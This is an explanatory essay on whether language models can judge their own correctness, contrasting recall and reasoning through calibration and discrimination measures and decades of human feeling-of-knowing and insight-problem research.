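# Why machine metacognition might work for recall but fail for reasoning

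## What it means for a model to know whether it knows

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking or knowledge and to act on that judgment. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1960s, mainly in memory. For example, people who cannot recall a name can predict better than chance whether they would recognise it. Researchers began to apply the term to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, in about 2023, according to *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026). The subject is of practical interest because models still make mistakes in the same confident tone they use for correct answers. A usable estimate of which answers are likely to be wrong would let developers withhold them, making models more reliable.

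Suppose a user asks a model for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, then gives it a word problem that takes ten steps of arithmetic. Each time, the model can answer, decline (abstention), or pass the question to a person, a search tool or a stronger model (deferral). Any rule for choosing among these needs a confidence signal, a number that estimates whether the model's answer is or will be correct. The model might state this number in its reply, or a developer might compute it from answer probabilities or internal activity.

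The birth year is a recall task. The model either learned the year in training or did not, and answering takes no intermediate steps. The word problem is a reasoning task, because the model has to work the answer out. It may have learned every fact and rule the problem requires and still make a mistake at step six.

Many real questions require both recall and reasoning. Calculating Darwin's age when *On the Origin of Species* was published requires recalling two dates and subtracting, and calculating a drug dose requires recalling the amount per kilogram and multiplying by the patient's weight. Whether a question requires recall or reasoning also depends on the model. A model that saw the word problem and its solution many times in training may recall the result, while one that doesn't know the botanist's birth year might derive it from the date of death and age at death.

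### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) sets out a framework that recent work on language models has taken up. It divides thinking into an object level, where remembering and problem solving happen, and a meta level, which holds a running model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow back down. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control can start, continue or stop an activity, but it brings back no information, so it depends on monitoring, even when the monitoring is imperfect.

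A search of memory uses both. When a person hears a question, they judge very quickly whether they know the answer, before they have retrieved it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. A person with a weak feeling may not search at all, and people with a stronger feeling search for longer before they give up. Nelson and Narens suggest that quiz-show contestants do something similar when they signal that they know an answer that hasn't yet come to mind.

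Monitoring can be consistent without being accurate. In some of Nelson and Narens's early experiments, people saw pairs of numbers and words once, then judged which ones they would later recognise. Their judgments were very consistent on a retest but predicted almost nothing about recognition. Nelson and Narens eventually concluded that the pairs had never registered well enough in long-term memory for people to monitor them. Likewise, if a model's confidence score is repeatable, that is not evidence that the score tracks correctness.

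A model can also monitor itself well but fail to use that monitoring to control its reasoning. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success before solving a problem and again after answering. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently spend more or less time reasoning about the problems they had rated as doubtful. Cao and colleagues then wrote an outside program that used the ratings to decide when to try again. On 1,859 problems, it raised the accuracy of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 48.3 to 56.9 percent. Extra attempts do not explain all of that gain, because the program averaged 2.4 attempts per problem, while a method that always made four and then combined them reached only 53.7 percent.

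The two ratings in that experiment differ in what information was available when the model gave them. The model gives question-time confidence after reading the question but before producing any part of the answer, and post-answer confidence after completing the answer and any written reasoning. Nelson and Narens make much the same distinction in people between prospective and retrospective judgments. Only a few words separate the two ratings for the botanist's birth year, but a page of working may separate them for the word problem. A developer who can rely on question-time confidence can defer the problem without having the model attempt it. Post-answer confidence requires the compute for a full attempt, but it can draw on everything in that attempt as evidence.

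The functional question is whether a given number tracks the model's correctness closely enough to act on. Answering it doesn't require a view on whether models have metacognition in the full human sense. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and mixed results on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, add that human confidence is usually thought to rest on a separate, second-order evaluation of one's own thinking, which a model may not form unless a prompt asks for it.

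### Three claims that can come apart

The idea that machine metacognition might work for recall but fail for reasoning combines three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

- **The inference claim.** Confidence is inferred from cues, meaning anything observable during processing, such as how familiar the question's terms are or how readily something comes to mind. The rival hypothesis is direct access, on which a monitor detects whether the answer is stored, independently of any attempt to retrieve it.
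- **The recall claim.** The available cues are good guides to correctness on recall tasks.
- **The reasoning claim.** The same kinds of cue are worse guides on reasoning tasks.

The inference claim has a long experimental history in people but is much less settled for models. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw on the psychologist Asher Koriat's view that people infer the feeling of knowing from accessible cues, but they say their own training method does not validate that process in a model. In one relevant experiment, they trained seven models on new facts and compared each model's accuracy with its yes-or-no judgment of whether it could answer. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six the judgment became worse at separating the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. A monitor that checked storage directly should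 have registered the new facts. However, the training might have damaged a direct read-out, so the result suggests inference but does not establish it.

The recall claim is plausible because familiarity and knowledge tend to have a common cause. If a person's name appears often in a model's training data, the person's birth year probably appears there too. Familiarity is a less reliable sign of knowledge when a name is famous but the particular fact is obscure, or when a wrong answer comes to mind easily. Nelson and Narens mention people who are asked for the capital of Australia, think of Sydney, and feel that they know the answer.

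For the word problem, the cues available before the model starts answering are less predictive of whether it will succeed. The problem's trains, prices and percentages are familiar whether or not the model will get through all ten steps. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599), and the wording may not indicate which attempts will fail. Length may still help, since a ten-step problem usually looks longer than a two-step one. A signal that tracks length could separate long problems from short ones, but it would not help predict which problems of the same length the model will get wrong.

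Inaccurate confidence on reasoning tasks would not by itself support the inference claim. A model with perfect direct access to its stored facts would do badly on these tasks too, because it has no stored answer to detect for a problem it has never solved. A model could also infer its confidence from cues that work very well for both recall and reasoning, and then the inference claim would be true and the reasoning claim false.

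### Calibration and discrimination

Testing any of these claims requires a measure of how good a confidence signal is. The most familiar measure is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, but it can mislead. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its calibration is perfect, even though its right and wrong answers get the same confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses a similar constant signal to make this point.

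The signal can't help decide which questions to answer, because every answer has the same confidence score. A threshold of 0.5 lets through all 40 errors, and a threshold of 0.7 blocks all 60 correct answers. No rule based on identical scores can do better than dropping questions at random, and dropping half of them that way leaves the expected error rate at 40 percent. The signal has no discrimination, which is the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

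Suppose a second signal assigns 0.95 to each correct answer and 0.85 to each wrong one among the same 100 answers. It is very poorly calibrated, since the answers marked 0.85 are all wrong, but a threshold of 0.9 admits every correct answer and no wrong ones. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. This error is 0 for the constant signal and 0.37 for the second, even though only the second separates correct answers from wrong ones.

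Calibration is still useful, because a developer who can tolerate one wrong answer in ten can set a threshold much more easily if 0.9 means 90 percent. It is also easier to repair than discrimination. A developer with some marked answers can relabel the scores to improve calibration, but relabelling cannot create discrimination. Grimbly (2026) notes in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a study of models answering in English and 16 African languages, that any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order does not change which questions to answer first. To keep to their English error rate, Grimbly's models could answer only 7.6 percent of one set of African-language questions, and this kind of recalibration did not raise that share.

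### AUROC and gamma

The usual measure of discrimination in machine learning is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that reach a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that do, as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on models that make predictions, describes it as how often you would win a bet that the correct answer has the higher score. The constant signal above has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, and the badly calibrated one has an AUROC of 1.

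Real signals fall in between. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, although its confidence exceeded its accuracy. Yona and colleagues report that most published values for factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent requires discarding 52 percent of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28 percent at 0.85. The loss falls below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher.

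AUROC also depends on which questions are in the test. In Grimbly's data, it averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Keeping only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, almost removed the gap. Mixing recall with reasoning creates a similar problem. Suppose a model answers 100 recall questions, gets 90 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It also answers 100 reasoning questions, gets 50 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Confidence doesn't vary within either kind of question, so the AUROC for each is 0.5. Pooling the 200 answers raises it to 0.74, only because confidence is higher on the easier kind. A developer who wants to know whether a signal works on reasoning therefore has to score the reasoning problems separately.

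Psychologists more often report the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. Take every pair made of one correct and one wrong answer. The pair is concordant if the correct answer has the higher confidence and discordant if the wrong one does. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D),

which runs from −1 through 0 (chance) to 1. If there are no ties, AUROC is simply C / (C + D), and it follows that gamma = 2 × AUROC − 1. A gamma of 0.5 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75.

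Gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are no ties in confidence. Let C be the number of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence, D the number in which the wrong answer does, and T the number of ties. AUROC gives each tie half a point, so 2 × AUROC − 1 becomes (C − D) / (C + D + T), while gamma leaves ties out and remains (C − D) / (C + D). Nelson and Narens preferred gamma partly because they considered it unaffected by ties. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) shows that ties do affect it, using an invented participant who recalls 30 of 50 words. Sorting the same confidence ratings into progressively fewer bins raises gamma but lowers the AUROC calculated from the same counts.

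| Confidence bins | C | D | T | Gamma | AUROC | 2 × AUROC − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 554 | 28 | 18 | 0.904 | 0.938 | 0.877 |
| 5 | 540 | 24 | 36 | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 425 | 15 | 160 | 0.932 | 0.842 | 0.683 |

Human experiments often use coarse rating scales, so their gammas may look better than the equivalent AUROC would.

Lucky guesses can make metacognition look worse than it is. Someone who guesses the right option and reports low confidence has judged their knowledge correctly, but the response is scored as a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, found that people who did better on multiple-choice mathematics also appeared better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In simulations, lucky guesses alone could produce this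 pattern, and in a final experiment it appeared with multiple-choice questions but not with free responses. A multiple-choice result from people is therefore not directly comparable to an open-ended result from a model, even when both use the same formula. Switching to another statistic is not an obvious fix either. Rahnev (2024) tested 17 measures of metacognition, including gamma, because researchers had mostly assumed their properties without checking.

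The largest mismatch is in which questions are judged. In the standard feeling-of-knowing experiment, people first try to recall the answers, then judge only the items they failed to recall, and the experimenter scores those judgments with a recognition test. A model's question-time confidence usually covers every question, including ones that are easy for it, and the score depends on whether the model produces the right answer. A human gamma of 0.5 may convert to an AUROC of 0.75, but it measures how well people sorted only the questions they had already failed to answer.

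## How people judge whether they know an answer

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard feeling-of-knowing experiment. People judge whether they would recognise answers they could not recall, then take a recognition test. One of Hart's test items, given in Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), was a question about the planets with the options Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In Hart's two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the judgments predicted fairly well which answers people would recognise.

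Hart proposed that the feeling of knowing comes from a monitor with direct access to what is in memory. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned and from relearning things they already know. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares it to the directory of a computer disk, which lets a user check whether a file exists without opening it. The idea explains both where the feeling comes from and why it is accurate. It can also be tested. If the monitor works independently of retrieval, it should still detect the right answer in memory when a wrong one comes to mind.

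Koriat argues that Hart's procedure assumes part of this theory. Suppose an experimenter asks for the name of the principality between France and Spain. If the person says Andorra, the experimenter moves on to the next question. If the person says Liechtenstein, the experimenter counts a failure of recall and asks for a feeling of knowing. Yet someone who says Liechtenstein may be just as sure as someone who says Andorra, and only the experimenter knows which answer is right. The request also reveals that the first answer was wrong, so a person who was torn between the two names can now work out that the answer is Andorra. In his own experiments, Koriat therefore asked for a judgment on every question, including the ones people had answered correctly.

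### Familiar questions

People may judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question seems, rather than by direct access to the answer in memory. For example, someone may feel that they know the answer to a question only because they know the names in it. Lynne Reder proposed this cue-familiarity account in 1987, and *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews the evidence for it. In Reder's experiments, people first judged how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in general-knowledge questions. The earlier exposure strengthened people's initial feeling of knowing without a matching improvement in their recall or recognition of the answers.

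Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) found a similar effect with word pairs. People learned two lists of pairs. When the second list repeated cue words from the first, people had stronger feelings of knowing about answers they could not recall. Repeating the answer words instead had no such effect. However, Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of these experiments the repeated cues also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. Familiar cues may therefore have strengthened the feeling of knowing partly by bringing more to mind.

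In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) studied this question using arithmetic. They gave people unfamiliar problems with two-digit numbers, such as 23 × 27, and repeated some many times so that people gradually memorized the answers. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the procedure. After seeing each problem, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it. They then had 20 seconds if they chose calculation, but only 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose recall, which is too short for most people to multiply two-digit numbers. Correct recall earned a much larger reward than correct calculation, so people had a reason to choose recall whenever they thought they knew the answer.

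When people chose recall, they could usually produce the answer, and when they chose calculation, they usually could not have recalled it. But Reder and Ritter also included problems that combined familiar numbers in a new way. For example, someone who had often seen 25 + 39 might now see 25 × 39, whose answer they had never learned. People were just as likely to choose recall for these problems as for the originals. How often people had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choice better than whether they knew its answer did.

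A monitor that checked storage should not have made this mistake, because no answer to 25 × 39 was stored. But people may have mistaken the problem for the sum they knew, 25 + 39, begun to retrieve 64, and taken that as a sign that they knew the answer. To rule this out, Schunn and colleagues included some problems that people often saw but seldom answered. On about five of every seven showings of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as the person had chosen between recall and calculation. The problems became familiar, but people knew only 9.6 percent of the answers, compared with 25.9 percent for ordinary problems. People still chose recall no less often for these problems than for ordinary ones they had spent as long looking at. They should have chosen it less often if the choice depended on starting to retrieve an answer.

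Familiarity was nevertheless a good guide for most of the experiment, probably because people had repeatedly studied the answers to most of the familiar problems. Choices between recall and calculation had a gamma of 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an operation the experimenters had invented. These figures measure how well people predicted their own recall, not whether they could predict which calculations they would get wrong.

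Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In the 19 people they analysed, activity on trials with successful recall already differed from activity on calculation trials between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. They suggest that the judgment starts from how easily a person takes in the problem, although the timing alone cannot establish that. They also note that the term "feeling of knowing" could cause confusion, because Reder's participants reported the feeling before searching their memory, while Hart's reported it after a search had failed.

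### What comes to mind

People who fail to recall an answer may still think of a first letter, a similar name, or the place where they once read it, which gives them more to judge by than the wording of the question. According to Koriat's accessibility account, the feeling of knowing reflects how much of this material comes to mind and how easily. People have no direct way to tell which fragments are correct, so wrong fragments should strengthen the feeling too.

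Earlier experiments could not test that prediction. In a 1973 study by Blake, people memorised three-letter strings, and the more letters they recalled correctly, the more often they expected to recognise the whole string. They expected to 32 percent of the time when they had recalled no letters correctly, and 73 percent of the time when they had recalled two. But Blake required everyone to write down three letters and counted only the correct ones. Koriat considers this circular, because it doesn't explain how people could tell which of their letters were correct.

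Koriat tested people's memory for four-letter strings such as TLBN and let them write down only the letters they thought they remembered. Their feelings of knowing rose with both the number of correct letters and the number of wrong ones. When people wrote the same number of letters, the feeling was stronger if they had started recalling them sooner. In the first experiment, feelings of knowing predicted recognition with an average gamma of 0.55. A count of the letters written, right or wrong, predicted it about as well, with a gamma of 0.58.

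### Combining the two cues

Cue familiarity is available as soon as a person reads the question, while accessibility requires at least a brief search. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore proposed that people use familiarity first, then accessibility. Familiarity produces an initial feeling of knowing and determines whether the person searches their memory. If they do, the amount that comes to mind can strengthen the feeling.

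In one example, Israeli participants were asked which US state Yale University is in. None answered correctly, but about 42 percent gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45 percent, but only 8 percent recognised it. Nobody answered the same question about the College of William and Mary, which was much less familiar to Israelis, and participants had only a weak feeling of knowing. The possible answers were the same for both questions, but people considered candidates only when they had heard of the university.

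To test the proposal, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote 72 questions in sets of four. The questions in one set were about the composer and the choreographer of *Swan Lake* and of a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name more composers than choreographers, so the composer questions should bring more possible answers to mind. Forty students each received half of the questions. They tried to answer, then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options.

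The estimates averaged 49 percent for questions about familiar things and 33 percent for unfamiliar ones. They averaged 45 percent when the category of possible answers was large and 38 percent when it was small, and category size mattered mainly for the familiar items. Higher estimates for large categories are strange, because having more candidates should, if anything, make the right one harder to find. In a further experiment, the combined pattern appeared when people delayed their judgments but not when they made them immediately, as the proposed sequence predicts. One weakness in the design is that questions with large categories were slightly easier, despite attempts to match difficulty, so real differences in knowledge may have contributed to the effect of category size.

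### Accurate judgment as a by-product of accurate memory

According to Koriat, people who judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind are usually right, because what comes to mind is usually correct. Suppose someone simply predicts success if any answer comes to mind and failure otherwise. On 100 ordinary questions, an answer comes to mind for 50, and 45 of these are correct, so 90% of the person's predictions of success are right. On 100 misleading questions, an answer again comes to mind for 50, but only 10 are correct. Only 20% of the predictions of success are now right, although the person is monitoring their memory in exactly the same way.

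In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) tested this prediction with real questions. In Experiment 1, 36 psychology students received 95 general-knowledge questions with one-word answers, including many that Koriat expected to mislead them. For each question, they wrote down an answer if they had one and estimated their chance of picking the correct answer from four options. They then took the multiple-choice test. On average, students recalled the correct answer to 26.2 percent of the questions and recognised it for 54.6 percent.

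Students' mean feeling of knowing was 94.8 percent after a correct answer, 84.2 percent after a wrong answer and 59.1 percent when they had no answer. Giving a wrong answer therefore felt much more like giving a correct one than like having no answer.

Koriat also scored each question on accessibility, measured as the share of students who produced any answer, and on the share of those answers that were correct. Fourteen students named a first Roman emperor, and none of them said Augustus. Only six answered a question about Bob Dylan's original surname, and all six correctly said Zimmerman. To separate accessibility from correctness, Koriat selected two groups of 37 questions in which about 54 percent of the answers were correct. Students produced answers to 64.5 percent of the questions in one group and 25.4 percent in the other. Even students who had left a question blank reported a stronger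 feeling of knowing if it came from the high-accessibility group, but they were not significantly better at recognizing the correct answer.

The main test was whether the feeling of knowing predicted recognition equally well for all kinds of question. Koriat separated the 52 questions that drew mostly correct answers from the 37 that drew mostly wrong ones, leaving out six that were evenly split.

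| Questions | Number | Gamma, all responses | Gamma, blanks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Mostly correct answers | 52 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Mostly wrong answers | 37 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The feeling of knowing predicted well whether students would recognize the correct answer on questions that drew mostly correct answers, but not at all on the others. Koriat had used the students' answers to classify the questions, so including the same answers when measuring accuracy could have produced this difference. But the difference remained when he used only the judgments students made about questions they had left unanswered.

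The overall gamma of 0.49 overstates how well these judgments would work as a confidence signal. Koriat split each student's judgments into a lower and an upper half before calculating gamma. This creates many ties, which gamma ignores. Students recognised 43.1 percent of the answers in the lower half and 68.3 percent in the upper half. If the halves were equal in size, those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63. Converting gamma to AUROC as though there were no ties would give about 0.75.

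Koriat's correlations across 37 questions of each type show why the accuracy of students' self-judgments depended so much on the type of question. Where answers were mostly correct, the number of answers students gave to a question had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of correct ones, so students tended to know the answers to questions that brought a lot to mind. Where answers were mostly wrong, the number of answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of wrong ones and −0.40 with later recognition. Students could therefore judge their knowledge accurately without detecting whether they were right, as long as the questions usually brought the right answer to mind.

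In Experiment 2, Koriat gave 30 other students only five seconds per question, told them not to search deliberately, and then gave them a two-option recognition test. When students gave no answer, their feelings of knowing averaged 76.1 percent for questions that had drawn mostly correct answers and 76.4 percent for those that had drawn mostly wrong ones. They recognized the correct answer 73.3 percent of the time for the first type and 43.9 percent for the second. Within the second type, gamma fell to −0.18, so students tended to do slightly worse on the questions they felt surer about. Koriat concluded that even a fast feeling of knowing reflects what a question brings to mind. However, five seconds is much longer than the 850 milliseconds Reder and Ritter allowed, and it gives first associations time to appear.

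A third experiment checked whether questions that draw many answers also leave more fragments when recall fails. Eighteen students wrote down any letters, similar-sounding words or other clues they could think of. After failing to recall an answer, they produced about 0.38 clues per question for questions that usually draw many answers, whether those answers are mostly correct or mostly wrong, and 0.17 for questions that rarely draw any. The numbers are small, but they differ in the direction Koriat's account requires.

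### Signs of direct access

Experiment 1 also produced a result that favours direct access. Students gave higher ratings after correct answers (94.8 percent) than after wrong ones (84.2 percent), which suggests that they could to some extent detect whether an answer was right. Koriat accepts that this reading is possible, but he offers another explanation, that correct answers come to mind more easily and people use that ease as a cue.

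Some evidence supports this. In Koriat's 1993 experiments, people began recalling correct information sooner than incorrect information, and the sooner they began, the stronger their feeling of knowing. In Experiment 2 of the 1995 study, students under time pressure produced answers to 12.3 percent of the questions that usually draw correct answers and 7.2 percent of those that usually draw wrong ones. Without a time limit, the two types had drawn similar numbers of answers. Time pressure also left a gap of only about one percentage point in feeling of knowing between correct and wrong answers, as one would expect if students had time to recall only the easiest answers. But Koriat did not time individual answers in the 1995 study, so his explanation for the gap in Experiment 1 remains an inference. He also allows that students may have judged some answers by their content. For example, a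 student who had lived in Canberra would have good reason to be sure it is the capital of Australia.

The misleading questions are harder for direct access to explain. In the upper half of students' feeling-of-knowing judgments on these questions, the average was 94.3 percent, but recognition was 30.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. If the students had never learned the right answers, that could explain why a monitor failed to predict recognition, but with nothing to detect, it should have produced weak feelings of knowing. A monitor might have responded to a wrong answer in memory, but then it was not detecting whether the right one was there. These results do not exclude a faint direct signal alongside the cues, but they show that any such signal was too weak to correct the errors the cues caused.

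Koriat (2000) argues in *The Feeling of Knowing* that people infer whether they know an answer automatically and outside awareness, and are conscious only of the resulting feeling. They may still experience this feeling as coming directly from memory. On this view, even a strong feeling of knowing is no evidence that the person has looked anything up in memory.

### Comparing people with group norms

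If people infer what they know from imperfect cues, someone with better cues might predict their memory more accurately than they can. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) tested this with 168 students. Each student took a set of questions they had failed to answer and ranked them by how strongly they felt they knew the answers. They then took a recognition test, relearned the answers, or tried to identify the answers when these flashed on a screen.

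Nelson and colleagues compared the students' own rankings with two predictors taken from other people. The percentage of other people who had recalled each answer, a measure of question difficulty, predicted a student's performance best, with a mean gamma of 0.38. The student's own feeling of knowing came next, at 0.28, and the average feeling of knowing among other people who had failed to recall the answer was worst, at 0.12. Question difficulty clearly predicted performance better than the students' own judgments in the two groups that took recognition tests, but not in the relearning or identification groups.

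Inconsistent rankings do not explain the result, because when students compared some of the same pairs of questions again, they made the same choice 83 percent of the time. Most of the changes involved questions that were tied or next to each other in their ranking. Their rankings also correlated more strongly with other people's feelings of knowing (0.41) than with their own later performance (0.28). This fits the idea that a question offers similar cues to everyone who reads it, including misleading ones.

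Students did know something useful about their own memories. For pairs of questions that were about equally difficult for people on average, students' feeling of knowing predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.34, while the small remaining differences in difficulty had a gamma of only 0.08. One student may have taken a geography course that another did not, for example, and average difficulty doesn't reflect this. A single accuracy score combines the ability to tell hard questions from easy ones and knowledge of one's own memory, but comparing questions of similar difficulty separates them. This comparison is equally useful for judging a model's confidence.

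### Confidence and the majority answer

After choosing an answer, people can also judge whether they know it by how consistently the evidence supports it. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Koriat proposes that a person choosing between two options draws a small sample of considerations from memory, such as associations, half-remembered facts and hunches. They choose the option that most of the sample favours, and their confidence depends on how consistently the sample supports it. People with similar experience draw on similar considerations, so they tend to reach the same answer.

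For example, suppose that 70 percent of the considerations in a shared pool favour option A, and that each person draws five at random. About 84 percent of people will choose A, and on average 77 percent of the considerations they draw will support that choice. The other 16 percent will choose B, with average support of 64 percent. People who choose A will therefore tend to be more confident, whether or not A is correct.

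Koriat had already found the corresponding pattern in a 1976 experiment, which he describes in the 1995 paper. English speakers guessed the meanings of words from unrelated languages and rated their confidence. They were more confident in their correct guesses than in their wrong ones for words that most people got right, but the reverse was true for words that most people got wrong.

Agreement does not seem to affect a fast feeling of knowing in the same way. In Experiment 2 of the 1995 study, the mean feeling of knowing was 78.4 percent for misleading questions that had drawn four or more different wrong answers and 77.5 percent for those that had drawn three or fewer. Koriat suggests that early in a search people respond to how much comes to mind, and that conflicts between clues affect them only when they begin to weigh the evidence.

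The self-consistency model also applies to one person who answers the same question on several occasions. Each time, they draw a new sample and may reach a different answer. The model predicts that they will be most confident when they give their usual answer, even if it is wrong.

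## How people judge whether they can solve a problem

Someone who has never solved a problem has no stored answer to partly remember, so they must use other cues to judge whether they can solve it. Janet Metcalfe compared such judgments with feelings of knowing in a 1986 experiment, which Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) summarise in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*. People ranked trivia questions they had failed to answer by how likely they were to remember the answers later. They also ranked insight problems, which people solve through a sudden change in how they understand them, by how likely they were to solve them. The trivia rankings predicted later memory well, but the correlation between the insight problem rankings and success was not distinguishable from zero.

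One of the insight problems in Metcalfe and Wiebe's study shows why people might find it hard to predict whether they will solve a problem. A woman has four pieces of chain, each with three links, and wants to join them into a closed loop. Opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3 cents, and she has 15 cents. Most people would probably first think of opening the end link of each piece and hooking it to the next, at 5 cents per join. This takes four joins and costs 20 cents, although after three joins, when the money runs out, the loop seems only one join away. The solution is to open all three links of one piece, for 6 cents, and close them around the ends of the other three pieces, for 9 cents. Someone reading the problem has no obvious way to tell whether that idea will occur to them.

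### Routine problems and insight problems

Metcalfe's result could mean that success on insight problems is unusually hard to predict, or that people are worse at predicting any problem solving than at predicting memory. Metcalfe and Wiebe distinguished between these explanations in their second experiment by comparing insight problems with exercises from a high-school algebra textbook, such as factoring x² + 6x + 9.

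The experimenter showed 73 psychology students problems of one kind and removed any that a student could solve immediately. Once a student had five unsolved problems, they ranked them by how likely they thought they were to solve each within four minutes, gave a probability for each, and then tried them. Each student then repeated the procedure with the other kind of problem. A ranking can be scored only if the student solves some problems and fails others, which left 48 students for the main analysis.

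| | Algebra | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 73% | 59% |
| Actual success | 55% | 34% |
| Gamma, student's own ranking | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gamma, ranking by group success rate | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Students could tell to some extent which algebra problems they would solve, but could hardly tell for the insight problems. Because a strict ranking has no ties, the average gamma correlations between students' rankings and their results convert exactly to average AUROCs of 0.70 for algebra and 0.54 for insight. Five problems per student is very few. The test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.10 for the average insight gamma, so a true average as high as 0.28 would be consistent with the data.

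The students were also overconfident about both kinds of problem, by 18 percentage points for algebra and 25 for insight. Metcalfe and Wiebe call the evidence for that difference fairly weak. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, and a change of scale could remove it because the two kinds of problem also differed in difficulty.

Group success rates show that some insight problems were consistently harder than others, but the students didn't notice which. Their low gamma therefore can't be explained by the problems being too similar in difficulty to rank usefully. The group success rates predicted a student's results much better than the student did. Each student's own results contributed to those rates, but only by about 2 percent. Nelson and colleagues had found a smaller advantage for group success rates on trivia questions.

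Students predicted their success on algebra moderately well, even though algebra is a reasoning task. The divide in this experiment is therefore between routine problems and insight problems, not simply between memory and reasoning. A plausible reason is that a student looking at x² + 6x + 9 can recognise the type of exercise and remember whether they have learned the method. In that case they are partly judging their memory for a procedure, although Metcalfe and Wiebe did not test which cues the students used. The algebra exercises were also short, and remembering the right method would predict success less well on a problem with many steps.

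### Feeling close to a solution

People can also judge their progress once they have started. Herbert Simon and his colleagues had proposed that people solve many problems by comparing the current state with the goal and choosing moves that reduce the difference, as in the children's game where a searcher is told they are getting "warmer". In another of the algebra exercises, 3a + 6b = 5 and 2a − b = 1, a student can rewrite the second equation as b = 2a − 1 and substitute it into the first, which gives 15a = 11. Only one unknown is left, so the student can see that they are nearly finished. But in the chain problem, the approach that seems closest to working doesn't lead to the solution.

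In a second 1986 experiment, Metcalfe asked people working on insight problems and anagrams to rate every ten seconds how close they felt to a solution. On 78 percent of the items they solved correctly, the rating rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the answer came. Ratings tended to climb more steadily before wrong answers.

Flat warmth was not a very reliable sign of a correct answer. Danek and Wiley (2017) report in *What about False Insights?* that 76 percent of correct answers followed a flat pattern, but so did 52 percent of wrong answers. On those figures, a rule that trusted answers after flat warmth and distrusted the rest would have an AUROC of only 0.62. Metcalfe and two co-authors later suggested that the rising pattern came from people talking themselves into an answer. Participants were supposed to respond only when they were certain, so someone with a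 passable idea had to become more confident in it before submitting it.

Metcalfe and Wiebe compared insight problems with algebra problems, collecting warmth ratings every 15 seconds. Warmth rose more gradually before correct algebra solutions than before correct insight solutions, with a gamma of 0.35 between the type of problem and the steepness of the rise. In a smaller experiment with 19 people, which used multistep puzzles instead of algebra, the gamma was 0.26. Both associations are modest, so many individual solutions must have gone against the trend.

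### Whether the insight is in the problem

Metcalfe and Wiebe conceded that they had no well-defined criterion for an insight problem and had mostly used problems that earlier authors called by that name. They proposed that a problem should count as an insight problem for a particular person if that person's warmth stayed flat until the solution appeared. They also suggested that a puzzle that requires insight from a beginner might be routine for an expert.

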